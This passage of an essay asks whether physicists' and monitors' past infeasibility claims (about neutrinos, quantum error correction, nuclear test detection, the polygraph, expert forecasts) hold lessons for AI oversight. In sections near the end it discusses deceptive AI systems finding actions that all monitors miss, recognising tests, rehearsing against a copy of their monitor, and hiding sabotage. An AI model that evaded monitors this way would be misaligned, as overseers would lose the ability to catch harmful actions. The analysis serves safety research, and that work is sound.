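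Parnas supported checking software, and in the late 1980s he helped Canada's nuclear regulator decide whether to trust the programs that shut down the reactors at the Darlington power station in Ontario. Reviewers wrote tables of what the programs should do in each condition, used the code to work out separately what they actually did, and compared the two. The process was slow and expensive, but the programs were small and the reviewers didn't have to deal with deliberate deception. The regulator eventually let the station run.

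## Two claims in physics: detecting the neutrino and correcting quantum errors

The critics of program verification and missile defence argued mostly from experience of how engineers work. Physicists who call something infeasible can often calculate how far out of reach it is. Two physicists did this in 1934 for detecting a particle called the neutrino, and several others did it in the 1990s for building large quantum computers. Their calculations were sound, but experimenters have since detected neutrinos and shown that they can correct errors in a quantum memory faster than new ones build up.

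### One reaction every five years

In beta decay, a radioactive nucleus emits an electron, and some of the energy seems to disappear. Wolfgang Pauli suggested in 1930 that an unseen particle with no electric charge carries it away, and Enrico Fermi soon built a theory on this idea. Hans Bethe and Rudolf Peierls then asked whether anyone could observe this particle, the neutrino. Bethe recalled in 1996 that they had thought of two ways. If the neutrino were magnetic, it would knock electrons out of atoms as it passed, but magnetism seemed far-fetched in a particle without charge. The other way was to observe beta decay in reverse, in which a neutrino enters a nucleus and makes it eject an electron.

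Bethe and Peierls estimated how often the reverse reaction would happen. Physicists express such a chance as a cross-section, σ, the area that each nucleus presents as a target. They got at most 10^−44 square centimetres. If a material has n target nuclei per cubic centimetre, a neutrino travels an average distance of 1/(nσ) before it reacts. Water has about 6.7 × 10^22 hydrogen nuclei per cubic centimetre, so the distance is

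1 / (6.7 × 10^22 × 10^−44) ≈ 1.5 × 10^21 cm

or about 1,600 light years of water. A gram of radium and its decay products emit roughly 10^11 neutrinos a second. (Strictly, these are antineutrinos.) If every one of them crossed a metre of water, one would react about every five years, and no detector of the time could have picked out that event from the constant background of cosmic rays and natural radioactivity. Bethe and Peierls wrote in *Nature* that there was "no practically possible way of observing the neutrino".

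They had thought it very unlikely that the more energetic neutrinos from cosmic rays would be easier to detect. They could not have considered nuclear reactors, because chemists did not discover fission until 1938. The fragments of a split uranium nucleus go through several beta decays, so a large reactor emits about 10^20 neutrinos a second, a billion times as many as the gram of radium. Bruno Pontecorvo pointed out in 1946 that reactors might be a strong enough source.

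### How Cowan and Reines found it

Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines, of the Los Alamos laboratory, first planned to put a detector near an exploding atomic bomb. They switched to a reactor in 1952, when they worked out how to remove most of the background signals.

At the Savannah River reactor in South Carolina, about 10^13 neutrinos crossed each square centimetre every second. One of the experiment's water tanks held about 200 litres, which contain 1.3 × 10^28 hydrogen nuclei. With the cross-section from 1934, the expected number of reactions per second in that tank is

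10^13 × 1.3 × 10^28 × 10^−44 ≈ 0.0013

or almost five an hour.

Five events an hour could have been hidden among thousands of other flashes, so Cowan and Reines needed a way to tell them apart. A neutrino that reacts with a hydrogen nucleus produces a positron and a neutron. The positron meets an electron almost at once, and both turn into gamma rays. The neutron drifts for a few millionths of a second until it is absorbed by cadmium, which Cowan and Reines had dissolved in the water for this purpose, and the cadmium emits more gamma rays. So they looked for pairs of flashes with the right energies and the right delay. Suppose background radiation produces one false flash of each kind every second. That makes 3,600 of each kind an hour, but two would fall within ten millionths of a second of each other, in the right order, only about once in 28 hours by chance.

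After months of collecting data, Cowan and Reines had evidence of about three neutrino reactions an hour, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. The rate fell sharply when they switched the reactor off, so the signal came from the reactor. The close match with the estimate above is partly luck, because two effects partly offset each other. Their detector missed most reactions, but reactor neutrinos react several times more often than the 1934 figure implies, because many have more energy than Bethe and Peierls assumed.

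Bethe judged that they had been "quite right" about the only way to observe a neutrino and "quite wrong" that nobody ever would. The cross-section was fixed by nature, but the word "practically" in their conclusion depended on the strength of the source and the size of the detector that laboratories had in 1934.

### Why noise seemed fatal to quantum computers

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each of which is 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, which can be in a combination of the two, written a|0⟩ + b|1⟩. Measuring a qubit gives 0 or 1, with probabilities that depend on a and b, and destroys the combination. Qubits can also become entangled, meaning that nobody can fully describe one without the others. In 1994 Peter Shor of Bell Labs showed that a large quantum computer could quickly factor very large numbers, which would break much of the encryption then in use.

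Rolf Landauer of IBM raised the main objection that May, Shor recalls in *The Early Days of Quantum Computation* (2022). Without error correction, a computation of N steps needs each step to be accurate to about one part in N. Breaking a real code might take a billion steps, and experimental physicists considered an accuracy of one in a billion absolutely impossible. Physics Today reported in March 1996 that Landauer also compared quantum computers to old analog machines. An ordinary chip can restore a slightly weakened 1 to a full 1, but a qubit can hold any mixture of 0 and 1, so a small error looks like a legitimate value and the errors add up. Landauer wanted every paper on the subject to carry a disclaimer that the scheme "probably will not work", according to Physics Today's *Quantum information is exciting and important* (2021).

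In *Maintaining coherence in Quantum Computers*, the physicist William Unruh calculated how quickly contact with the surroundings would ruin a quantum memory. He found that the chance of survival falls exponentially as the memory grows. If each qubit has a 99.5% chance of staying intact, for example, a memory of 1,000 qubits survives in 0.7% of runs, and one of 10,000 qubits in about one run in 6 × 10^21. Rerunning the program until it works therefore doesn't solve the problem.

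In *Quantum Computing* (August 1996), the Paris physicists Serge Haroche and Jean-Michel Raimond compared the number of operations a qubit could survive with the number it would need to survive. They estimated that to factor a 400-bit number, a qubit would have to last about 4 × 10^11 times as long as one operation. In the best ion-trap device of the day, it would have to stay undisturbed for a year. Faster operations would help only up to a point, because the laser that drives them also disturbs the qubit. They put the limit for devices of this kind at about 3 million operations, too few by a factor of more than 100,000. They concluded that large-scale quantum calculations would remain "an impossible dream for the foreseeable future".

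Engineers protect ordinary data by keeping several copies and taking a majority vote. That looked impossible for quantum data, because the no-cloning theorem shows that nobody can copy an unknown quantum state.

### Correcting a state without copying it

Shor found a way around the theorem in 1995. The simplest version spreads one qubit over three, so that a|0⟩ + b|1⟩ becomes a|000⟩ + b|111⟩. None of the three qubits holds a and b by itself, so they are not copies of the original. If noise flips the first qubit, the state becomes a|100⟩ + b|011⟩. The computer then measures whether qubits 1 and 2 match and whether 2 and 3 do. Only the second pair matches, so the computer identifies qubit 1 as the faulty one and flips it back. The measurement shows where the error is but gives no information about a or b, so it does not destroy the combination.

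The same measurement also deals with the analog errors Landauer described. If noise rotates the first qubit slightly, the state becomes mostly the correct one, with a small part in which that qubit has flipped. Checking whether the qubits match forces the state into one or the other. Usually this removes the error, and occasionally it produces a complete flip, which the computer can correct.

Quantum states can also have phase errors, which change the sign of b, and the three-qubit code makes these errors three times as likely. Shor realised that a standard operation turns phase errors into flips, so a version of the same code can correct them. He combined the two versions into a nine-qubit code that corrects both kinds of error.

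Haroche and Raimond knew about such codes and did not think they would help. The computer has to perform the checks with the same imperfect equipment, so they expected correction to add errors of its own and to become exceedingly difficult beyond a few operations. This was a reasonable objection, and whether it is right depends on the numbers. Suppose that a code survives any single fault but that there are 100 pairs of places, including places in the correcting equipment, where two faults together defeat it. If each place fails with probability p, the corrected operation fails with a probability of about 100p². When p is 2%, this comes to 4%, and correction makes things worse, as they expected. When p is 0.1%, it comes to 0.01%, a tenfold improvement. Applying the code again to the corrected qubits gives

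0.1% → 0.01% → 0.0001% → 0.00000001%

In this example the threshold is 1%. If the error rate is below that, engineers can make errors as rare as they like by adding qubits. Several groups proved that such thresholds exist, assuming that errors are not too common or too strongly correlated. Preskill (2021), in *Quantum computing 40 years later*, writes that this theorem was in place by the end of 1996, two and a half years after Shor's factoring method.

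The dispute continued that November in letters to Physics Today, published as *Future of Quantum Computing Proves to Be Debatable*. Christopher Monroe and David Wineland, who had built the ion-trap device, called the pessimism premature and described the obstacles as technical rather than fundamental. Haroche and Raimond replied that error-correcting codes would not make large-scale quantum computing feasible, and that time would settle the question, though it might take a decade. There was still no clear answer in 2012, when Haroche and Wineland shared the Nobel Prize.

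### Below the threshold

Google's *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024) answered the question in August 2024. The surface code arranges qubits in a grid and repeatedly compares neighbours. Its size is measured by its distance, d, and a code of distance 7 can correct any three errors at once. If the error rate per operation is below a threshold, each increase of two in the distance should divide the encoded qubit's error rate by a fixed factor, while above the threshold larger codes should do worse. Simulations in *Fault-tolerant thresholds for quantum error correction with the surface code* (2013) had put this threshold between 0.5% and 1.1%.

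Google's researchers compared codes of distance 3, 5 and 7 and found a factor of 2.14. The largest code used 101 qubits and had an error rate of 0.143% per cycle of correction, so the fitted rates for the three sizes are about

0.655% → 0.306% → 0.143%

The stored information also lasted 2.4 times as long as it would have in the best single qubit on the chip. Earlier experiments had demonstrated parts of error correction, but none had clearly shown errors falling in this way as the code grew.

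Many applications need error rates below one in ten billion. At a factor of 2.14, that would take 22 more increases in distance and about 5,200 physical qubits for each corrected, or logical, qubit. The outlook improved considerably in October 2026, when *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (Potter, 2026) reported an experiment on Helios, a trapped-ion computer made by Quantinuum. Each step up in code size cut errors by a factor of about 12, and the largest code made about five errors per million cycles. *'A new record in quantum error correction'* (Hughes, 2026) describes this as a sign that reliable machines may need far fewer qubits than researchers had thought.

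The error rate of five in a million is for storing information. Operations between two logical qubits went wrong about seven times in 100,000. The physicist Steven Flammia cautions in The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026) that more complex operations may not keep errors as low. Helios has 98 physical qubits, whereas known useful applications need around 100 logical ones. Quantinuum projects that 30,000 physical qubits would be enough for 100 logical qubits with error rates of one in a trillion.

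Google's experiment shows that correction can remove more errors than it adds, so the sceptics' reasoning was wrong. But part of their forecast has held, because nobody has yet used a quantum computer to factor a 400-bit number. Someone who took "the foreseeable future" in 1996 to mean thirty years would have been right to believe Haroche and Raimond.

### Kalai's objection

*Quantum Error Correction* (2019) acknowledges that a few prominent sceptics remain. One is the mathematician Gil Kalai, who questions the assumption that errors are only weakly correlated. His paper *The Fully Depolarizing Noise Conjecture for Entangled Physical States* (2026) defends a conjecture from 2006 that whenever two qubits are entangled, some of the noise wipes out both together. Suppose each operation wipes out the pair of qubits it acts on 0.5% of the time, and engineers entangle two qubits indirectly, through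 a third. The usual models imply that noise wipes out those two together about 0.0025% of the time, while Kalai expects a rate close to 0.5%. Error-correcting codes rely on large entangled states, so if Kalai is right, errors will hit many qubits at once, and a larger code will not help much.

Experimenters could test the conjecture on existing machines with three or four qubits, which makes it a good infeasibility claim in that respect. Kalai considers it still open and distrusts some of the published evidence. He sees no conclusive proof even of a 20-qubit result that Google claimed in 2019, and he wants outsiders to have access to the raw data.

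Quantinuum's result, published 17 days after Kalai's paper, is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the conjecture. Quantinuum's largest code has 37 qubits, and operations on Helios have an error rate of roughly 0.1%. For a code of that size and joint noise at that rate, Kalai's simple model of the bursts implies that ten or more qubits fail together in at least 0.024% of cycles, almost 50 times the total error rate in the experiment. Some bursts would do no harm, and Kalai does not specify the exact rate, so the result does not rule out weaker versions of the conjecture.

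Correlated errors do occur. On Google's earlier chips, bursts of them came about every ten seconds and kept larger codes from reducing the error rate below one in a million cycles. Google redesigned part of the chip, and the remaining bursts come about once an hour. Nobody yet knows what causes them, and they keep the error rate from falling below about one in ten billion.

### How long the answers took

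| Claim | Made | Answer on paper | Demonstration | Years from claim to demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can practically observe neutrinos | 1934 | 1946 (reactors as a source), 1952 (paired signal) | 1956 | 22 |
| Noise will defeat large quantum computers | 1994–1996 | 1995 (codes), 1996 (threshold theorem) | 2024, for stored information | 28–30 |

Answering both claims took a long time, but for different reasons. Answering Bethe and Peierls required the nuclear reactor, an invention from another field, and then about another decade of work. The theoretical answer to Landauer came almost at once, but experimenters then spent 28 years making qubits good enough to use it.

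### Whether the lesson applies to AI

Some arguments that understanding AI is infeasible resemble the neutrino estimate. A language model does have far too many neurons for people to study one by one, just as the neutrino's cross-section really is tiny. But the conclusion that nobody will ever describe all the neurons also assumed that people would do the work. AI agents now do much of it, which changes the calculation roughly as reactors changed the neutrino estimate.

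Quantum error correction is a closer parallel to AI oversight, because AI developers also hope to build a reliable safeguard from several unreliable monitors. Both depend on the parts failing at different times. Physicists can measure how often errors coincide and expect that rate to hold, because noise doesn't adapt to the code. But an AI system trying to avoid detection could search for an action that every monitor misses, and the monitors would then fail together when they were most needed.

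Cowan and Reines could also trust their tests. A neutrino reacts at the same rate whether or not anyone is measuring it, so they could test for neutrinos by comparing results with the reactor on and off. But AI models often identify a situation as a possible test, so a detection rate measured in the laboratory may not hold elsewhere. AI developers also have no theorem that gives them a threshold to aim for.

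Delay also matters more for AI than it did for the neutrino. Neutrinos were no harder to detect in 1956 than in 1934, so physicists lost only time by taking 22 years. AI models become more capable every few months, and a method that would have worked on this year's models may arrive too late for the ones that need it. AI may shorten the wait by doing some of the research, but an optimist who cites these two cases has to explain why a working method would come sooner than it did in physics.

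## Two claims about catching concealment: nuclear tests and the polygraph

Unlike a neutrino, a government testing a nuclear weapon in secret tries to hide, as does a spy taking a polygraph (lie-detector) test, and as a deceptive AI system would. Around 1960, several influential American experts thought that seismologists could not police a ban on underground nuclear tests, and they turned out to be largely wrong. In 2003, a panel of scientists concluded that the polygraph could not pick out spies among government employees, and that conclusion has held so far.

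### One explosion to learn from

In July 1958, American, British and Soviet scientists met in Geneva to work out how to detect violations of a nuclear test ban. They soon agreed about tests in the air and the ocean. Deep underground tests were harder, because the rock traps the radioactive debris and only seismic waves get out. Thousands of earthquakes a year produce similar waves, and the experts had data from only one fully contained underground test, a 1.7-kiloton American explosion called Rainier. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT.)

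*Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes the method the experts had in mind. An explosion pushes the ground outwards in all directions, so every distant station should first record an upward movement. An earthquake should make the ground at some stations move down first. The experts recommended a network of about 170 stations and expected it to identify 90% of the earthquakes that were as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have to investigate the rest, which the Soviet side estimated at 20 a year and the American side at 100.

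Within months this looked too optimistic. New tests in Nevada suggested that far more earthquakes than expected would resemble a 5-kiloton explosion, and that background noise would often hide the first movement. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress in 1959 that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year could not be told apart from such an explosion, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation calculated that a country could muffle a test by conducting it in a large underground cavity, perhaps weakening the signal 300-fold. Hans Bethe, who 25 years earlier had dismissed the possibility of detecting the neutrino, helped present this theory to the Soviet delegation, although he supported a ban. The physicist Edward Teller, who opposed one, compared detecting secret tests to police chasing bootleggers and thought the bootleggers had a great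 advantage.

The two governments never agreed on inspections. By early 1963 President Kennedy wanted eight to ten a year on Soviet territory, while Khrushchev, who suspected espionage, would accept two or three. The treaty they signed that summer banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not underground.

### How the estimates went wrong

By the early 1970s it was clear that about zero earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China were indistinguishable from a 5-kiloton explosion, compared with Romney's 100 to 500. Richards and Zavales trace the difference to three estimates that were all too pessimistic. Romney thought that about 20,000 earthquakes a year reached magnitude 4, but the number is closer to 7,500. He expected the proposed network to work reliably only down to a magnitude of 4 to 4.5, whereas sparser networks later reached 3 to 3.5. He also underestimated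 the signal that a Soviet test would produce. The formula he apparently used for the magnitude m of a test with a yield of Y kilotons was

m = 3.9 + 0.67 log₁₀ Y

which gives about 19 kilotons for a magnitude of 4.75. Measurements at the main Soviet test site later gave

m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

so an explosion of only 2.5 kilotons there would produce the same magnitude.

Seismologists also found a better way to tell explosions from earthquakes. Both send waves through the Earth's interior and along its surface, but an earthquake's surface waves are usually several times stronger than those of an explosion with similar interior waves. The first large study of this difference appeared in 1963, too late to affect the negotiations. A later study of events of magnitude 4.5 or higher found that 90% were clearly earthquakes because they were too deep or too far out at sea to be explosions. Comparing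 the two kinds of waves was enough to identify the rest.

Governments carried out more than 1,500 underground tests in the three decades after the 1963 treaty. These tests gave seismologists the data they had lacked in Geneva. The US government also increased its funding for seismology more than twentyfold. By the late 1960s, monitoring met the standard the United States had wanted in 1963. The pessimists had extrapolated from very little data, and much of the evidence against them came from underground tests that a full ban would have prevented.

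### The Senate vote and North Korea's test

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans nuclear explosions of any size. The US Senate rejected it in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48, according to the USIS Washington File's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1999). Ratification needed 67 votes in favour. Senators disagreed about whether the United States could maintain its weapons without testing them, and about whether other countries would cheat. The Arms Control Association reports that witnesses who supported the treaty conceded that some small tests might go undetected, but called them militarily insignificant.

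In 2002 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences reviewed these objections. According to its summary, which appears in the Acronym Institute's *US National Academy of Sciences Report on CTBT, July 31* (2002), a complete monitoring network would detect any test of a kiloton or more with high confidence if nobody tried to hide it. The committee judged that even a country that did try could not confidently hide a test larger than 1 or 2 kilotons. It also noted that the often-cited muffling factor of 70 came from a single, very small test.

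In October 2006, North Korea carried out an underground nuclear test that US intelligence put at less than a kiloton, according to the Nautilus Institute. Although the treaty organisation's network was only about 60% operational, more than 20 of its seismic stations recorded the explosion, one as far away as South America, and governments received a first automatic analysis in less than two hours, according to the CTBTO's *2006 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test*. Seismic waves alone could not prove that the explosion was nuclear, but two weeks later a station in northern Canada, 7,500 kilometres away, detected radioactive xenon that matched a release from the test site. North Korea had announced its plans six days before the test, so the case is good evidence of what the sensors can detect, but not of whether they would catch a country trying to hide a test.

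The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) found that monitoring had improved more than experts had predicted in 1999. The monitoring network could by then detect unmuffled tests well below a kiloton anywhere in the world. In Asia, Europe, North Africa and North America, a country that wanted to keep its risk of detection below 10% would have to keep a test under a kiloton even if it muffled the explosion.

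### Below 500 tonnes

In February 2026, the CTBTO (2026) put the network's detection threshold at about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb. It had certified 307 of 337 planned facilities, which together monitor seismic waves, sound in the air and oceans, and radioactive material in the air.

That month the United States accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Christopher Yeaw of the State Department pointed to a magnitude 2.75 event that a station in Kazakhstan recorded, and said China had muffled the explosion, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*. China denied it. The CTBTO reported two tiny events, 12 seconds apart, and said it could not determine their cause from this data alone. Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian monitoring organisation, said the waves were consistent with an explosion,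 but the signal was weak and came from one station, so a natural event was still possible (NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026)).

Seismologists can't tell a muffled large explosion from an unmuffled small one by its magnitude. An unmuffled explosion of magnitude 2.75 would have a yield of about 5 tonnes if the formula for the Soviet site held for such small events, or about 36 tonnes by a formula for Nevada. A test of several hundred tonnes would therefore have produced a signal this small only if it was muffled. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov 2026) lists the remaining possibilities: the event was too small for the network, analysts missed it, or it never happened.

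Inspectors could probably find evidence of a test above about 100 tonnes if they knew where to look and nobody obstructed them. But they can't use the treaty's inspection powers until it enters into force, which requires nine more ratifications. The United States is still trying to detect smaller nuclear tests, and in September 2026 it set off an underground chemical explosion for that purpose, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026).

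The claim that seismologists could not police a ban on underground tests of several kilotons has been refuted. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S. Should Reject Ratification of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* makes the stronger claim that in 1999 nobody could verify a ban on tests of every size, and that nobody can now. This claim has held so far and probably always will, because better sensors lower the detection threshold without bringing it to zero.

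How much the gap matters depends on what a country could gain from small tests. The 2012 review found that Russia and China could use them to modernise their arsenals, but would probably need several tests of more than a kiloton each to deploy a fundamentally new strategic weapon. Several tests are harder to hide than one. If each test has a 10% chance of being detected, independently of the others, a country that needs ten tests has a 35% chance of hiding them all.

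### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

A polygraph records bodily responses such as heart rate while someone answers questions, and an examiner uses them to judge whether the person is lying. US agencies have used it both to investigate particular crimes and to screen employees who are not suspected of anything. The Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, sponsored a review of the evidence on screening, the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003).

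The review found that polygraph tests about a specific incident could distinguish lies from truth "at rates well above chance, though well below perfection". Its accuracy index is the chance that a randomly chosen liar looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen truthful person, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect test 1. The median across 52 laboratory datasets was 0.86, and the reviewers thought that real-world tests were less accurate.

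They then assumed a better polygraph, with an index of 0.90, and imagined testing 10,000 employees, including 10 spies. The examiners can choose how suspicious a result must look before someone fails.

| Setting | Spies who fail | Innocent people who fail | Spies who pass | Share of failures who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Strict | 2 | 39 | 8 | 4.9% |

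The sensitive setting catches most of the spies, but investigators would have to find them among 1,606 people. The strict setting classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly but misses eight of the ten spies. Passing everyone would classify 99.9% of employees correctly.

The problem comes mainly from how rare spies are. If a share p of employees are spies, and the test fails a share s of spies and a share f of innocent people, then the share of failures who are spies is

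ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

At the sensitive setting, s is 80% and f is 16%, so a spy is five times as likely to fail the test as an innocent person. A failed test is therefore useful evidence when suspicion is already strong. If half of the 10,000 employees were spies, the test would catch 4,000 of them and flag 800 innocent people, so five in six of those who failed would be spies. But when only one employee in 1,000 is a spy, failing the test raises the chance that someone is a spy to only about one in 200. For half of those who fail to be spies, a test that still caught eight spies could flag only eight innocent people instead of 1,598.

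Doctors also screen for rare diseases with imperfect tests, but they usually have a more accurate second test for people who test positive. The reviewers found no such test for spies. Repeating the polygraph might help if its errors were independent. If people took three independent tests at the sensitive setting, about five spies and 41 innocent people would fail all three, which is much better than the result of one test at the strict setting. But someone who fails because accusations make them anxious will probably fail again.

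This weakness has to do with what the polygraph measures. Fear of being caught can change a person's heart rate, but so can fear of being wrongly accused, and the reviewers found no developed theory of what separates the two. They therefore expected further work on the polygraph to bring only modest improvements. They also warned that trained spies might learn to beat it. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (Fienberg, 2002), a statement by the statistician who chaired the review, adds that the reviewers found no studies of tests on alleged spies or terrorists.

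### Has anything overturned the verdict?

*Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2018) reviewed research from the 15 years after 2003 on a common form of polygraph test. It found that the quality of the studies had changed little and that the main conclusions reached in 2003 still stood. Supporters of the technique claimed it was at least 90% accurate. Even if the test caught 90% of spies and failed only 10% of innocent people, screening 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, would flag nine spies and 999 innocent employees.

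The 2003 reviewers also considered voice analysis, facial expressions and measurements of brain activity. Some looked promising, but none had outperformed the polygraph. A replacement with the polygraph's catch rate would need a false-alarm rate below about 0.08% for half its alarms to be correct. To be reasonably confident of such a rate, researchers would have to test about 3,700 truthful people under realistic conditions without a false alarm. No lie detector is known to have come close, so the verdict on screening has held so far.

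Agencies had other reasons to keep the polygraph. People who believe it works may confess or decide not to break the rules, whether or not it does. The Department of Energy was still using it in 2009, when the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* listed ending employee screening as an option for Congress. According to the 2003 review, the danger is that officials who trust the polygraph too much will relax other precautions.

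### Which of the two AI monitoring resembles

An underground nuclear explosion produces seismic waves even if the government responsible denies it. Some AI misbehaviour leaves similarly solid evidence, such as the network records of a sandbox escape. Developers can compare those records with the agent's actions and activations, much as the CTBTO compares seismic data with xenon measurements. AI investigators also give developers a follow-up procedure that polygraph examiners lacked.

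Detecting a deceptive intention is more like using a polygraph. Researchers look for patterns in a model's activations or words that tend to accompany deception, but those patterns may also appear when an honest model writes a story about a liar or suspects it is being tested. Researchers have no secure theory of how to tell deception from these other cases. They also can't independently check what a model believes, so they have no ground truth against which to test such a theory.

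AI monitoring also produces many false alarms when its targets are rare. If ten in a million actions are sabotage, a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate raises about 1,000 false alarms for each real one, even if it catches all ten. The problem is less severe when a developer wants to know whether a model is deceptive at all. Unlike 10,000 employees, 10,000 copies of a model share the same weights, so one finding may apply to them all. Deception may also be less rare among new models than spies are among employees.

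Seismologists learned from hundreds of real explosions, whereas AI developers have a few real incidents and many staged ones. In staged incidents, as in the mock crimes used in polygraph studies, the subject may know that nothing is at stake. Countries also risk detection whenever they rehearse a way of hiding nuclear tests, but an AI system with a copy of its monitor could rehearse in private.

AI developers also lack an agreed threshold. Governments still argue about nuclear tests below 500 tonnes, but they know roughly what the network can detect and what a country could learn from a smaller explosion. Nobody has worked out how much sabotage an AI system could commit unnoticed before it became dangerous. A plan that takes hundreds of steps gives monitors many chances to catch it, as a long series of nuclear tests would. But a single subtle flaw in a safety test might do serious harm, and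 it could leave as little evidence as the tremor in Kazakhstan.

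## How accurate expert forecasts of technology have been

The neutrino, the missile shield and the polygraph show how an infeasibility claim can fail or hold, but not how often each happens. The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke wrote in his 1962 book *Profiles of the Future* that when a distinguished but elderly scientist calls something possible, he is almost certainly right, and when he calls it impossible, "he is very probably wrong". Clarke meant "elderly" partly as a joke, since he applied it to any physicist over thirty. SF Encyclopedia's *Clarke's Laws* describes this rule and Clarke's two other laws as guidelines rather than laws.

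Arthur C. Clarke concluded that the leading expert in a field is not the most reliable guide to its future, because too much knowledge can hinder imagination (reprinted in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke*, 2017). His example was Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus but dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine" in 1933, nine years before the first nuclear reactor ran.

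### Why Clarke's rule is not evidence

The physicist Chad Orzel, in *Thoughts on Clarke's Laws*, objects that both halves of the rule are frequently wrong. Scientists have correctly judged many things impossible. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual-motion machines or methods for squaring the circle. Nobody has built such a machine, and in 1882 a mathematician proved that squaring the circle with ruler and compass is impossible. Few people tell stories about the Academy's good judgment, because no breakthrough followed.

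An event such as a reactor starting up can show that a claim of impossibility was mistaken, but no comparable event marks a correct claim. Suppose scientists make 1,000 such claims and 40 turn out to be wrong. If writers retell 30 of the wrong ones and 10 of the right ones, someone who reads all the stories would conclude that 75% of the claims failed, instead of 4%. Physicists retell the neutrino story partly because Bethe and Peierls were wrong, so it can't provide a base rate either.

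To find out how often impossibility claims prove wrong, researchers would have to collect every such claim from some place and period before checking how any of them turned out. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, did something similar for Americans' predictions about technology. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions that things would stay as they were did about as well as predictions of change. This is hard to reconcile with Clarke's rule, although predicting that people will go on using gas lamps differs from calling electric light impossible. Expertise in the particular technology made predictions neither more nor less accurate, so Clarke was right that experts in a field had no special foresight.

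### What happened when experts said "impossible"

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected 82,361 probability estimates from 284 experts over about 20 years, mostly on politics and economics. *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (Epstein, 2019) reports that 15% of the events the experts called impossible or nearly impossible happened, and more than a quarter of the events they called certain failed to happen.

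The 15% has to be compared with how often the outcomes would have happened anyway. *Expert Political Judgment* explains that a typical question offered three outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. One of the three had to happen, so the odds of an average outcome were 1 to 2. The odds of an outcome that experts had dismissed were 15 to 85, or about 1 to 5.7. An expert was therefore about 2.8 times as likely to dismiss an outcome that did not happen as one that did. This number, called the likelihood ratio, would have been about 25 if only 2% of the dismissed outcomes had happened. So when an expert called an outcome impossible, that was evidence against it, but much weaker evidence than the word suggests.

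The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2005) points out that Tetlock left out questions the experts would have considered dumb, which removed most of the questions they agreed on. The experts might have done very well on those. This omission matters less for claims about AI oversight, because experts disagree about those claims too.

A bigger difference is that Tetlock's experts mainly forecast one to five years ahead, so they were saying "not by then" rather than "never". In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* (Knowledge at Wharton), Tetlock says that people expect too much change in the short term and too little in the long term. If so, a sceptic who says something won't happen by a near date is more likely to be right than one who says it never will.

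Part of the reason may be that small chances add up faster than people expect, a tendency that Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, describe as well established. Suppose a sceptic gives a breakthrough in interpretability a 3% chance in any one year. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one breakthrough in 30 years is

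1 − 0.97^30 ≈ 60%

This sceptic can reasonably predict failure next year, but not permanent failure. The cumulative chance of success would grow more slowly if one undiscovered obstacle made every year's attempt likely to fail.

Some experts were also much more willing than others to rule things out. Tetlock called experts who explained most events with one big idea "hedgehogs" and those who drew on many ideas "foxes". According to LeCompte, in *Expert Political Judgment*, hedgehogs gave probabilities of 0% or 100% more often, and giving them any reasonable amount of extra credit for bold successes didn't make up for their mistakes. Epstein adds that hedgehogs did especially badly on long-term forecasts in their own specialty. When events proved them wrong, they adjusted their beliefs by only 19% of the amount that probability theory prescribed, compared with 59% for foxes.

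Expertise can still improve forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues complain that reviewers exaggerated how badly the experts had done. They later scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead, and found that specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. The samples were small, and the questions concerned things that change slowly. Still, knowing how countries build a bomb seems to have helped, and knowing how neural networks work might give a similar advantage.

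### What happened when experts said "very likely"

Most studies of technology forecasts have tested claims that something will happen by a certain date, rather than claims that it is infeasible. In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute listed 100 innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), eight experts rated each forecast on a five-point scale and judged about 45% of them accurate. For forecasts about computers and communication, the figure was about 80%.

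Kahn and Wiener's forecast that computers would be widely used in business was among their four best-rated. Their four worst-rated forecasts included two kinds of human hibernation and cheap, reasonably effective ground-based defence against ballistic missiles. They made the missile defence forecast well before David Parnas called the software for a missile shield untrustworthy.

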